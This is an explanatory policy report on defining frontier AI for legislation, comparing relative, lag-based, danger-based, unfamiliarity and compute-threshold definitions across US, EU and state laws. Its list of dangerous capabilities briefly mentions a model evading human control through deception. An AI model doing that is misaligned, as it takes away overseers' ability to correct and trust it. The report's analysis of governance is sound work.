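# Defining the AI Research Frontier for Policy: Near-Frontier Systems and Speculative Future AI

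## Why policy needs a line between near and distant AI

A legislator who drafts a bill on advanced artificial intelligence must specify which systems it covers. At the start of December 2026, members of the US Congress had three such bills to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These bills and laws all target frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or close to the highest capability reached so far. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and analysis.

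Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues rate the strongest of the three bills, would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it this month, they would start in mid-2028 and would mostly govern models that nobody has trained yet. Bills are also slow to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces another of the three, the FRONTIER Act, from a discussion draft of June 4 to a bill introduced on July 23. In those seven weeks alone, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 family and the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to the research group Epoch AI.

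So the drafter needs a line somewhere ahead of the present. It should separate near systems, which people can already test or can describe with some confidence based on what they have tested, from distant ones, which people can so far only imagine.

### Three separate choices

To draw a line between near and distant AI, the drafters of a law or report must choose which systems to cover, how far ahead to look, and what counts as evidence about systems that do not exist yet. They often make these three choices as if they were one.

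The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sets its subject, time horizon and evidence cutoff independently. It covers general-purpose AI and the risks that arise at the frontier, considers how capabilities might change by 2030, and draws on evidence published before December 2025.

Specifying which systems a rule covers does not set the period it covers. A rule for "the most capable models" with no end date applies to the models of 2027 and to those of 2040, which may have little in common. A bill can also take effect immediately but describe a very distant system. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which their summary defines, without a date, partly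 as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance.

A time horizon also leaves open which systems a rule covers. Two drafters who look two years ahead can still disagree about whether to cover a handful of large companies or anyone with a sufficiently capable model. Press accounts of the FRONTIER Act differ on this point. WLRN describes duties that depend on a company's revenue and resources, while Saxena describes duties that depend on what a system can do. A small firm with a very capable model could be exempt under the first kind of rule but covered by the second.

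The choice of what evidence to accept is the easiest to overlook. Suppose three drafters agree to cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) and to look as far as 2030. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software task an agent can complete had been doubling about every seven months, a trend that would bring agents to tasks of several days by 2030. A drafter who accepts only demonstrated abilities will write rules for today's agents. One who also accepts trends will write rules for agents that work alone for days. A third, who also accepts arguments about what might happen, will add rules for AI that automates AI research, where experts disagree about how much progress would speed up. The drafters will write quite different laws even though they agreed on the systems and the horizon. Their disagreement reflects what Bengio and colleagues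 call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before evidence of a risk is firm and waiting until it may be too late.

### How general-purpose models improve

How long any line between near and distant AI remains valid depends on what makes next year's models better than this year's. A modern model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, images and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the output is wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

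Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs use more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred million billion billion operations, and that the compute used in the most compute-intensive runs grows about fivefold a year. Lawmakers have used compute as a legal test because models that use more of it have tended to be more capable, and because it is fairly easy to count. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats compute as the key to progress, with algorithms and data also important. Companies spend accordingly. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

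Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods have improved it by a factor of roughly two to six a year. At a factor of three, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need a third of that in a year and a ninth in two. These gains multiply with growth in compute, so a developer that also uses five times as much compute as the year before gets the equivalent of a ten- to thirtyfold increase.

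The quality and amount of training data also matter. Training sets have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, from billions of data points to trillions.

After pre-training, developers refine the model for particular uses in a stage called post-training. They may train it further on examples from one field, or reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct proof or working code. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent gains to this stage. Post-training also includes distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it helps others catch up cheaply. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

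Inference compute is the computing power a model uses when it answers, as opposed to when it is trained. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they have more computing power for those steps. This complicates drafting policy, because a model can become more capable after training, with its weights unchanged, when someone pays for longer answers or connects it to better tools.

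### Benchmarks and the current pace

Most claims about the speed of AI progress rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method that let people compare models on the same test. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that a test becomes "saturated" once models learn to ace it, and that scores on the harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. Frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be very hard, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

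There are two common ways around saturation. One is to merge many benchmarks into a single scale, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. The other is to measure the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long those tasks take a human professional. This measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

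Three figures from the autumn of 2026 give a sense of the pace:

- The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, as Epoch AI calculates. Models without reasoning advanced by 6 points a year.
- The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later.
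- Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR reached this estimate after an 11-week study inside the company, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The last figure is the most striking but also the least general, since it covers only one company and what METR calls "well-specified tasks". METR gives it "with high uncertainty", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026). However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. If so, a drafter who watches only the size of training runs would have missed the acceleration.

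Benchmark figures also somewhat overstate what the models can do. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that models' ability to do real research lags far behind what benchmark trends imply and that the gap is widening. Naam bases this on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Measurement is also becoming difficult, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) mention in the full title of their November update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The figures are good evidence of fast change on tasks that a machine can grade, but weaker evidence about everything else.

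### Two ways to misplace the line

A line drawn too close to the present is soon outdated. Suppose a bill written in December 2024 had defined the frontier by OpenAI's o1, then the top model on the Epoch index with a score of 142.7. Eight months later GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-5, scored 145.9. By June 2026 the top score was 162.5. If the law named the models it covered, it would miss every important successor, and if it covered everything at o1's level or above, it would soon include models well behind the frontier.

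Even careful reports run the same risk. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the most capable systems had a 50% success rate on software tasks of just over two hours. That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR estimated about 12 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The interval around that estimate is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Even the low end is more than double the report's figure. Forecasts can fall short as well. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher describes software forecasts made on January 14 for all of 2026 as "much too conservative" about a month later.

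A line drawn too far into the future rests on guesses. Under the Sanders and Casar definition, an official would have to judge whether a model matches "human cognitive performance." The answer depends on which tasks one picks, and the published summary does not appear to pick any. Leading models already beat PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, but Bengio and colleagues also found them failing to count the objects in a picture. Most of the tests that might settle the question for later systems do not exist. Second Thoughts pointed out in 2025 that nobody can forecast how the models of 2027 and 2035 will score on benchmarks hard enough to challenge them, because nobody has built those benchmarks. A supporter of the ban could fairly answer that its aim is to stop such a system from ever appearing, which needs no forecast, but someone would still have to decide which training run to halt and on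 what grounds.

### Just behind and just ahead

Much of the practical argument is about systems near the frontier, and "near-frontier" has two senses.

The term "near-frontier" can describe a system slightly behind the best. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who ran workshops on regulating frontier AI in 2023, distinguished a "thin" frontier of models with unprecedented capabilities from a "thicker" one that also includes some systems behind the leading edge. They wanted the regulator to have the power to update its criteria regularly as the thicker frontier moves. Kimi K3, a recent example of a model within it, came out in July 2026 with an index score of 157.3, close to the 158.6 that had led the field in March. Its lag of about four months is shorter than the seven-month average for Chinese models since 2023 given in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient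 Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. These systems matter to policy because far more people can obtain them, so a dangerous ability that only a few companies control this year may be on home computers the next.

In the other sense, a near-frontier system is slightly ahead of the best, a foreseeable next step that developers could reach with more compute and better versions of their existing methods. Toner and Fist had this sense in mind when they reported researchers' fears about misuse of systems "not far beyond today's frontier". Some such systems already exist but are not public. The Indian Express reports that the METR study of Anthropic covered three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. The company's staff were using such models every day when outside legislators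 would still have considered them future systems.

Models slightly behind the frontier and models slightly ahead of it call for different evidence. Anyone with access can test a model slightly behind, but outsiders must infer what a model slightly ahead can do from trends, unless its developer lets them examine it. Models also move quickly from the second group to the first. In July 2025, GPT-5 was still slightly ahead of everything on the market. It led the Epoch index in August, and by April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had slightly exceeded its score.

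## Competing definitions of the frontier

Whether GPT-5 was still a frontier model after Kimi K2.6 overtook it depends on the definition. At least four kinds of definition are in use, which sort models by comparison with the best at the time, by how long they have trailed the best, by how dangerous they could be, or by how little regulators understand them. None is generally accepted. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (November 2026) still finds "no single agreed definition" and lists the view that "frontier AI" is simply hype among the meanings in use.

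The definitions differ partly because they were written for different purposes. The British government had to set the agenda for a two-day summit. An industry body had to decide which companies could join. A group of researchers who wanted outside auditors to inspect AI companies had to say which companies they meant. A definition that works for deciding whom to invite can fail in a statute. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that this happens because a legal term often stands in for what the lawmaker cares about, and the two can diverge as the technology changes. It calls the result "governance misspecification".

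### Matching today's best models

Before the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (*AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* used the same wording and stated that the definition was "for the purposes of the Summit".

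*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, uses a slightly wider definition. It keeps the comparison with today's best models but adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Narrow AI is built for one task or a small set of tasks.

This definition is relative and sets no minimum level of capability, so the best models of any year qualify, even if none of them is dangerous. It also depends on what "today's" means. If the word refers to November 2023, the threshold is fixed, and even open models that run on a home computer now meet it. If it refers to the day the reader applies the definition, the threshold rises whenever a new model becomes the most advanced. Later users have mostly assumed a moving threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues,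 2024) borrows the British definition but refers to "the most advanced systems", without "today's". The companies that made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit did the same, judging by the wording in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*.

Taken literally, "match" is a strict requirement. Kimi K3 scored at least five points below the top model on Epoch AI's index at release, so it did not match the best model. The plural "models" suggests the drafters had a leading group in mind, but they did not say how large the group is or how far its last member can trail the leader.

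### Less than a year behind

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up in July 2023, began with an even stricter definition. According to *Frontier AI*, a short history of the term (Nerlich, 2023), the founders referred to models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, that covered only future models.

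The Frontier Model Forum has since lowered its threshold from above the leading models to below them. Its *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use conventional benchmarks or "high-risk capability assessments", which test for dangerous abilities. The Forum made this definition wider than the state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work.

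A model passes the test if it beats every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A model therefore stays in the category until a better one has been widely available for 12 months. By March 2026, for example, a model well ahead of GPT-5 led Epoch AI's index. If that model was widely available by then, GPT-5 will drop out by March 2027, at least a year after it lost the lead. Kimi K3 failed the literal British test but passes this one easily, because in July 2026 it only had to beat models that were already in wide use before GPT-5 came out.

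*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a test similar to the Forum's. Under this test, a general-purpose model or system is at the frontier if it is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" across a wide range of general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues see the inclusion of systems, meaning a model together with the software and tools around it, as the main difference from the Forum's version.

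Two smaller differences in wording could also change which models qualify. A general-purpose model with middling overall scores might meet the Forum's test if it beat every older model at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software, whereas Brundage and colleagues count only general ability. The Forum also measures a model's age from when its developer deploys it widely, while "the state-of-the-art" could include a model that its developer has never released.

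Brundage and colleagues measure capability, rather than computing power or spending, because it is more directly related to risk. They concede that the reach of a fixed lag depends on the pace of progress. At the pace Epoch AI measured before reasoning models, a one-year lag covered anything within 6 points of the leader on its index. At the pace since then, the same lag covers a range more than twice as wide, about the gap between OpenAI's o1 and Kimi K3. The auditing proposal partly allows for this by applying different levels of scrutiny. All frontier AI would get the lowest of four levels of audit, and the companies closest to the state of the art would soon move up to the second.

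### Dangerous capability

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks ...". Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks, so the term "foundation model" overlaps heavily with "general-purpose model". The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

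The word "could" is important because the paper calls for developers to assess risks before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, so the definition can't be limited to models already proven dangerous. According to the paper, no foundation model deployed at the time had capabilities this dangerous, but regulators should assume the next generation might. Under this definition, the frontier therefore probably began with the successors to GPT-4, which was itself at the frontier under the British definition of 2023.

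The British government briefly used this definition too. Nerlich reports that in September 2023 the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and defined frontier AI as foundation models with capabilities that could "severely threaten public safety and global security". By the end of October, its summit papers used the relative definition, which does not mention danger.

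Defining the frontier by danger ties the rules to the harm they are meant to prevent. The drawback is that someone must judge how dangerous a model might be before deciding whether the rules apply to it, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that there was no rigorous way to do this for a model still in planning. Some of them preferred instead to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, which an official could recognise from a developer's plans without first assessing the danger. They also warn of "regulatory creep" if officials can keep adding to the list of dangerous capabilities, and they describe their own definition as too imprecise for legal use. Lawmakers have mostly turned to training compute instead, which a developer can estimate before training starts.

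Other definitions mention both rank and danger. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that is cutting-edge, state-of-the-art or highly capable, and adds that such models "also may possess" hazardous capabilities. The word "may" makes those capabilities optional, so a harmless model at the top of the rankings would still qualify.

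### Unfamiliarity

The fourth kind of definition depends on what regulators know about a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a guide from the Institute for Law and AI for people who draft frontier AI laws, suggests an "epistemic element" to separate "well-understood models that pose only known risks" from poorly understood ones whose risks may be unfamiliar and hard to predict. The institute considers this test because new models tend to have abilities nobody predicted, which is one of the main reasons for having a frontier category.

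One definition of the frontier follows the precedent of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which bars companies from manufacturing a "new chemical substance" without a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of the substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new. A listed chemical may be highly poisonous, since listing means only that regulators are familiar with it. An AI model would likewise leave the frontier category once regulators understood its capabilities and risks well enough, and other rules would have to deal with any dangers they had found.

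The institute admits that this would be hard to put into practice. Understanding of a model comes in degrees, whereas a chemical is either on the list or not. The law would need either a measurable proxy for unfamiliarity or a procedure for a regulator to classify models.

Anderljung and colleagues sketch one approach, in which a regulator would start from the most capable models that testing has shown to lack dangerous capabilities, exempt any model likely to perform worse, and regulate only those that exceed them. Each newly cleared model would narrow the regulated category. However, it is hard to tell in advance which models will perform worse. A model trained with less compute may use a better algorithm or better data, and any such difference could make it riskier than the models already cleared. They quote a definition from 2023 work by Toby Shevlane and colleagues that reflects this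 concern. It covers models that are close to or above the average of the most capable ones and are also "different from other models" in scale, design or mix of abilities, so a near-copy of a well-studied model would fall outside it.

The analogy with chemicals is also imperfect because a substance keeps its properties after the agency lists it, while a model's abilities can grow after release. Users can fine-tune it on specialised data, prompt it to reason step by step, or connect it to a search engine. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, one user found a string of characters that made it malfunction. A regulator who declared a model familiar might have to reverse that decision when someone gave the model new tools. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accounts for this by letting the boundary of the frontier shift with "tools, permissions and operating environments" as well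 as technical progress.

### Five test cases

All four kinds of definition cover a new general-purpose model that outperforms all others, could be very dangerous and has not yet been studied. They disagree about models that meet only some of these conditions. In the table below, "in" means that a model counts as frontier.

| Case | Matches the current best | 12-month test | No more than a year behind | Dangerous capability | Unfamiliarity |
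|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model that rivals have overtaken | Out | In until a better model has been in wide use for 12 months | In for a year, then out | In | Out once regulators understand it |
| Small model distilled from a leader | In only if it equals the leaders | In if it beats every model in wide use for a year | In if it trails by a year or less | In if it could be dangerous | Depends on whether a copy counts as new |
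| Narrow biology model | Out, unless the text adds narrow AI | Out | Out | Out, even if dangerous | In, unless the law is limited to general models |
| One developer far ahead | Leader in, rivals out | Leader in, rivals out after 12 months | Leader in, rivals out after a year | Everyone with a potentially dangerous model in | Leader in, rivals in until regulators understand their models |
| A year with no progress | Leaders in, plus any rival that catches up | Only the single best model in | The best model and its equals in | No change | Fewer and fewer models in |

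The distilled model is a realistic case. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford tried to recreate ChatGPT by training Meta's LLaMA model on sample answers from an OpenAI model. Anderljung and colleagues report that this cost less than $600. The Stanford team later took its model, Alpaca, offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions stayed public. A comparison with the best models will usually exclude such a copy, because the copy tends to fall short of the model it learned from. The tests with a one-year lag are more likely to include it, because it appears soon after the original. Under the unfamiliarity test, a regulator who had studied the original might assume that the copy was familiar too, which could be a mistake because a copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

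The narrow biology model exposes a gap that most of these authors know about. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models, even those dangerous enough to qualify, because they argue that anyone who builds one intends or at least foresees the harm, so targeted laws and liability can deal with it. But an example in their own paper suggests that the people who build a dangerous narrow model need not have intended any harm. Researchers set a system built to find medicines to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

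The UK government was more cautious in 2023, leaving narrow AI out of its definition but keeping it on the summit's agenda because nobody could be sure how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular areas of risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* covers models at the frontier of "general-purpose or specialized domains". The Bletchley wording also includes narrow AI but requires narrow systems to match the capabilities of today's most advanced models. A protein-design tool cannot match a general-purpose model at most things, so this requirement only makes sense if one compares the tool with others in its field.

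When one developer is far ahead, the 12-month test excludes its rivals abruptly, but only after a year. Suppose a company releases a model in January that is far better than anything else. For the rest of the year its rivals remain frontier developers, because they only have to beat models that have been out for 12 months. The following January they all drop out, although their own models have not changed. If the leader never deploys its model widely, that model never enters the comparison, and the rivals can stay in indefinitely. Under a strict reading of the British definition, the rivals fall outside the rules on the day the leader's model appears, even if their models were among the most capable in the world a month earlier.

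A year without progress would expand the frontier under one definition and shrink it under the others. The group of models that match the best would grow as rivals caught up. The Forum's category would shrink, because once the leading model has been in wide use for a year, every other model has to beat it to qualify. If two models tie for first place, neither qualifies. Brundage and colleagues expect a slowdown to leave "very few systems" in scope under their test as well, although a model that equals the best would still count. Under the unfamiliarity test, the category would empty as regulators came to understand the existing models. That is perhaps the most sensible of these results, since there would be less left to discover, but some of the models regulators understood might still be dangerous.

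### When a dangerous model leaves the category

The most important case for policy is a dangerous model that is no longer the most capable. Suppose a general-purpose model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon. While it leads the field, its developer must follow the frontier rules. Once better models appear, a relative definition stops counting it as a frontier model, either immediately or after a year, even though it can still give the same help.

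The danger may even be greater by then. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people who advise governments, says that models behind the frontier will probably be available to more people, and more kinds of people, than frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years, and that users posted LLaMA's weights online within a week of Meta giving researchers access. Open models bring each level of capability to home computers within about a year, so a test with a 12-month lag stops covering that capability at about the time people can run it at home.

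One answer from defenders of relative definitions is that new models deserve priority because they are new. Brundage and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, the most capable systems have the least understood risks. They also estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, so evaluators have to choose which models to study. What they learn from the leading models can help them judge weaker models that later pose similar risks.

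Another answer is that a model's danger depends on the world around it. Anderljung and colleagues, who define the frontier by danger, accept that a model could stop counting as frontier as society's defences improve and people understand the risks better. The clearest example is a model that finds security flaws in software. It is a serious threat when it appears, but defenders can use it too, and if they patch the flaws first, it is much less useful to an attacker a year later.

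A third answer is that systems that leave the frontier category can still be regulated. The 2023 guide describes "frontier AI" as a helpful term for the most advanced models of the moment, but warns that AI governance should not cover only those models.

The argument from better defences is convincing for software, provided that people install the patches. It is much weaker for biology, where a year is probably too short to develop and distribute protection against a new pathogen. The shortage of evaluators is a reason to prioritise which models they examine first, but it does not justify releasing a model that they have already found to be dangerous. The third answer holds only where other rules for older models exist.

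A law could avoid most of the conflict by using different tests for entry and exit. Evaluators would examine models that meet a relative test, and only those found dangerous would stay under restrictions after better models appear. This approach is compatible with the view of Anderljung and colleagues, who expect that once regulators have identified some dangerous systems, regulators will be able to recognise training runs likely to produce the same capabilities, even when those runs do not advance the state of the art.

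The drawback of defining the frontier by danger is that the number of covered developers would keep growing as dangerous capabilities became cheaper to build. The regime in *Frontier AI Regulation* depends partly on few developers having the resources to build such models. If millions of people could build them, *Frontier AI Regulation* would put more effort into regulating their use and protecting the public from dangerous uses. A definition based on danger still covers a dangerous model when a better one exists, but at some point there would be too many developers to enforce the rules.

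### The word "frontier"

Some critics object to the word "frontier" itself. Buhl and colleagues use the term "frontier AI" throughout their paper but acknowledge in a footnote that Helfrich criticised it in 2024. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor because of its history. In the American past, the idea of a frontier of land up for grabs provided "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation", and the essay warns that it could do the same for AI.

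Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who was due to take part, wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the government had let industry set the agenda. OpenAI seems not to have coined the phrase. Nerlich found it in Chinese news reports from 2018, including one about remarks by China's science minister, and in academic articles by Chinese authors from 2019, where it was a neutral or positive term for leading research. Stilgoe's point about the agenda is harder to dismiss, because the 2023 paper that gave the term its association with danger had several co-authors from OpenAI, and the leading developers created the Forum.

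Some replies to such objections predate Helfrich's critique. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* mentions someone who associated "frontier" with American expansion and colonialism, but adds that the word tends to be well received in Washington, at least among Democrats. It cites Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the proposed Endless Frontier Act. This is a reason to expect the word to persuade people, but it does little to answer critics who dislike the word because it makes expansion sound attractive.

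The term "frontier" conveys that a model's status depends on its position among others at a given time. The obvious substitutes have different meanings. "Advanced AI" sounds neutral but leaves open which systems count as advanced, and it does not necessarily separate the leaders from everyone else. "Frontier" is therefore useful to a drafter who wants a relative definition, but "highly capable foundation models" would work just as well for one who wants to cover dangerous models whatever their rank.

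Such a drafter also has a legal reason to avoid the word "frontier." *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes that courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their widely shared ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts intend. If a statute used the word without defining it carefully, a company with a dangerous two-year-old model could argue that the law was not meant to cover it.

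## Training compute as the legal test

Lawmakers have mostly defined the frontier by training compute because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows how dangerous the model will be. The company can do this because it has to reserve the chips in advance.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives further reasons for using training compute as the legal test. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can verify how much compute a developer used without learning its secrets. The threshold is hard to evade, since cutting compute to stay under it generally produces a weaker model. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small firms.

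Training compute is only loosely linked to danger. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller errors when they predict text, a regularity known as a scaling law. Models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can pose greater risk because people can misuse their abilities and rely on them more heavily. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

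### Counting the operations

A short formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split their training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network performs about one multiplication and one addition with each parameter to make its prediction, and the training algorithm then needs about four more operations per parameter to work out the correction. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number used.

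The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well under half the usual American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with a model of the same size.

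An inspector can check such a figure against the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100 chip, running at its full speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, Llama's total would have taken 20,000 of these chips about ten weeks. In practice, chips run well below full speed, so the job would need more chips or more time.

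There is no standard method for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about this, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so the next leading model will exceed a threshold by a wide margin under any method. The lack of a standard matters more to a developer whose model falls just under the threshold, where a small difference in method determines whether the law applies.

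The choice of which computing to include matters more. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. The largest addition they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a regulator who counted fine-tuning would have to keep measuring.

Lawmakers have generally counted more than pre-training compute. An explanatory recital in the EU AI Act suggests adding up pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The case for ignoring these stages is weaker now than in 2024, since Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent gains to post-training.

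### Comparing the legal texts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. The broad definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order told the Commerce Department to turn this definition into technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, an interim definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold for biology covered some of the narrow models that most definitions of the frontier exclude.

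*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reports that the most capable models at the time had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the 10^26 threshold was at least twice what any of them had used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remained in other texts.

Legislators tried two different ways of keeping California's SB 1047 current. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. If better methods later let a developer match such a model with a tenth of the compute, the law would still apply. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced this clause with a cost condition, so that a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more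 than $100 million to train.

The May clause would have brought efficient models under the bill as the technology improved. The cost condition would have removed large models from its coverage as computing became cheaper. The final version also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, for more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute figures, but changing the dollar amounts would have required a new statute. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

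SB 53, which California enacted a year later, keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations but replaces the test of the model's cost with one of the company's revenue. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, is a "frontier developer", and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

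New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, has the same compute threshold and $500 million revenue condition. Illinois's SB 315 appears to follow the pattern. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites analysts at the law firm DLA Piper who think a federal draft that used the $500 million figure drew on the laws of all three states. Because these states put the definition in a statute, their legislatures have final authority over it.

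The EU AI Act instead bases its test on capabilities. Article 51 applies to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition is relative, much like the British one of 2023. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet it, but the developer can try to rebut that presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold after considering factors such as its parameters, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission may amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

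Press accounts of the *FRONTIER Act* disagree, but the bill's July text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) bases its duties on compute and money, not on what a system can do. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer enters the "large" tier if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that each tier also carries the duties of those below it.

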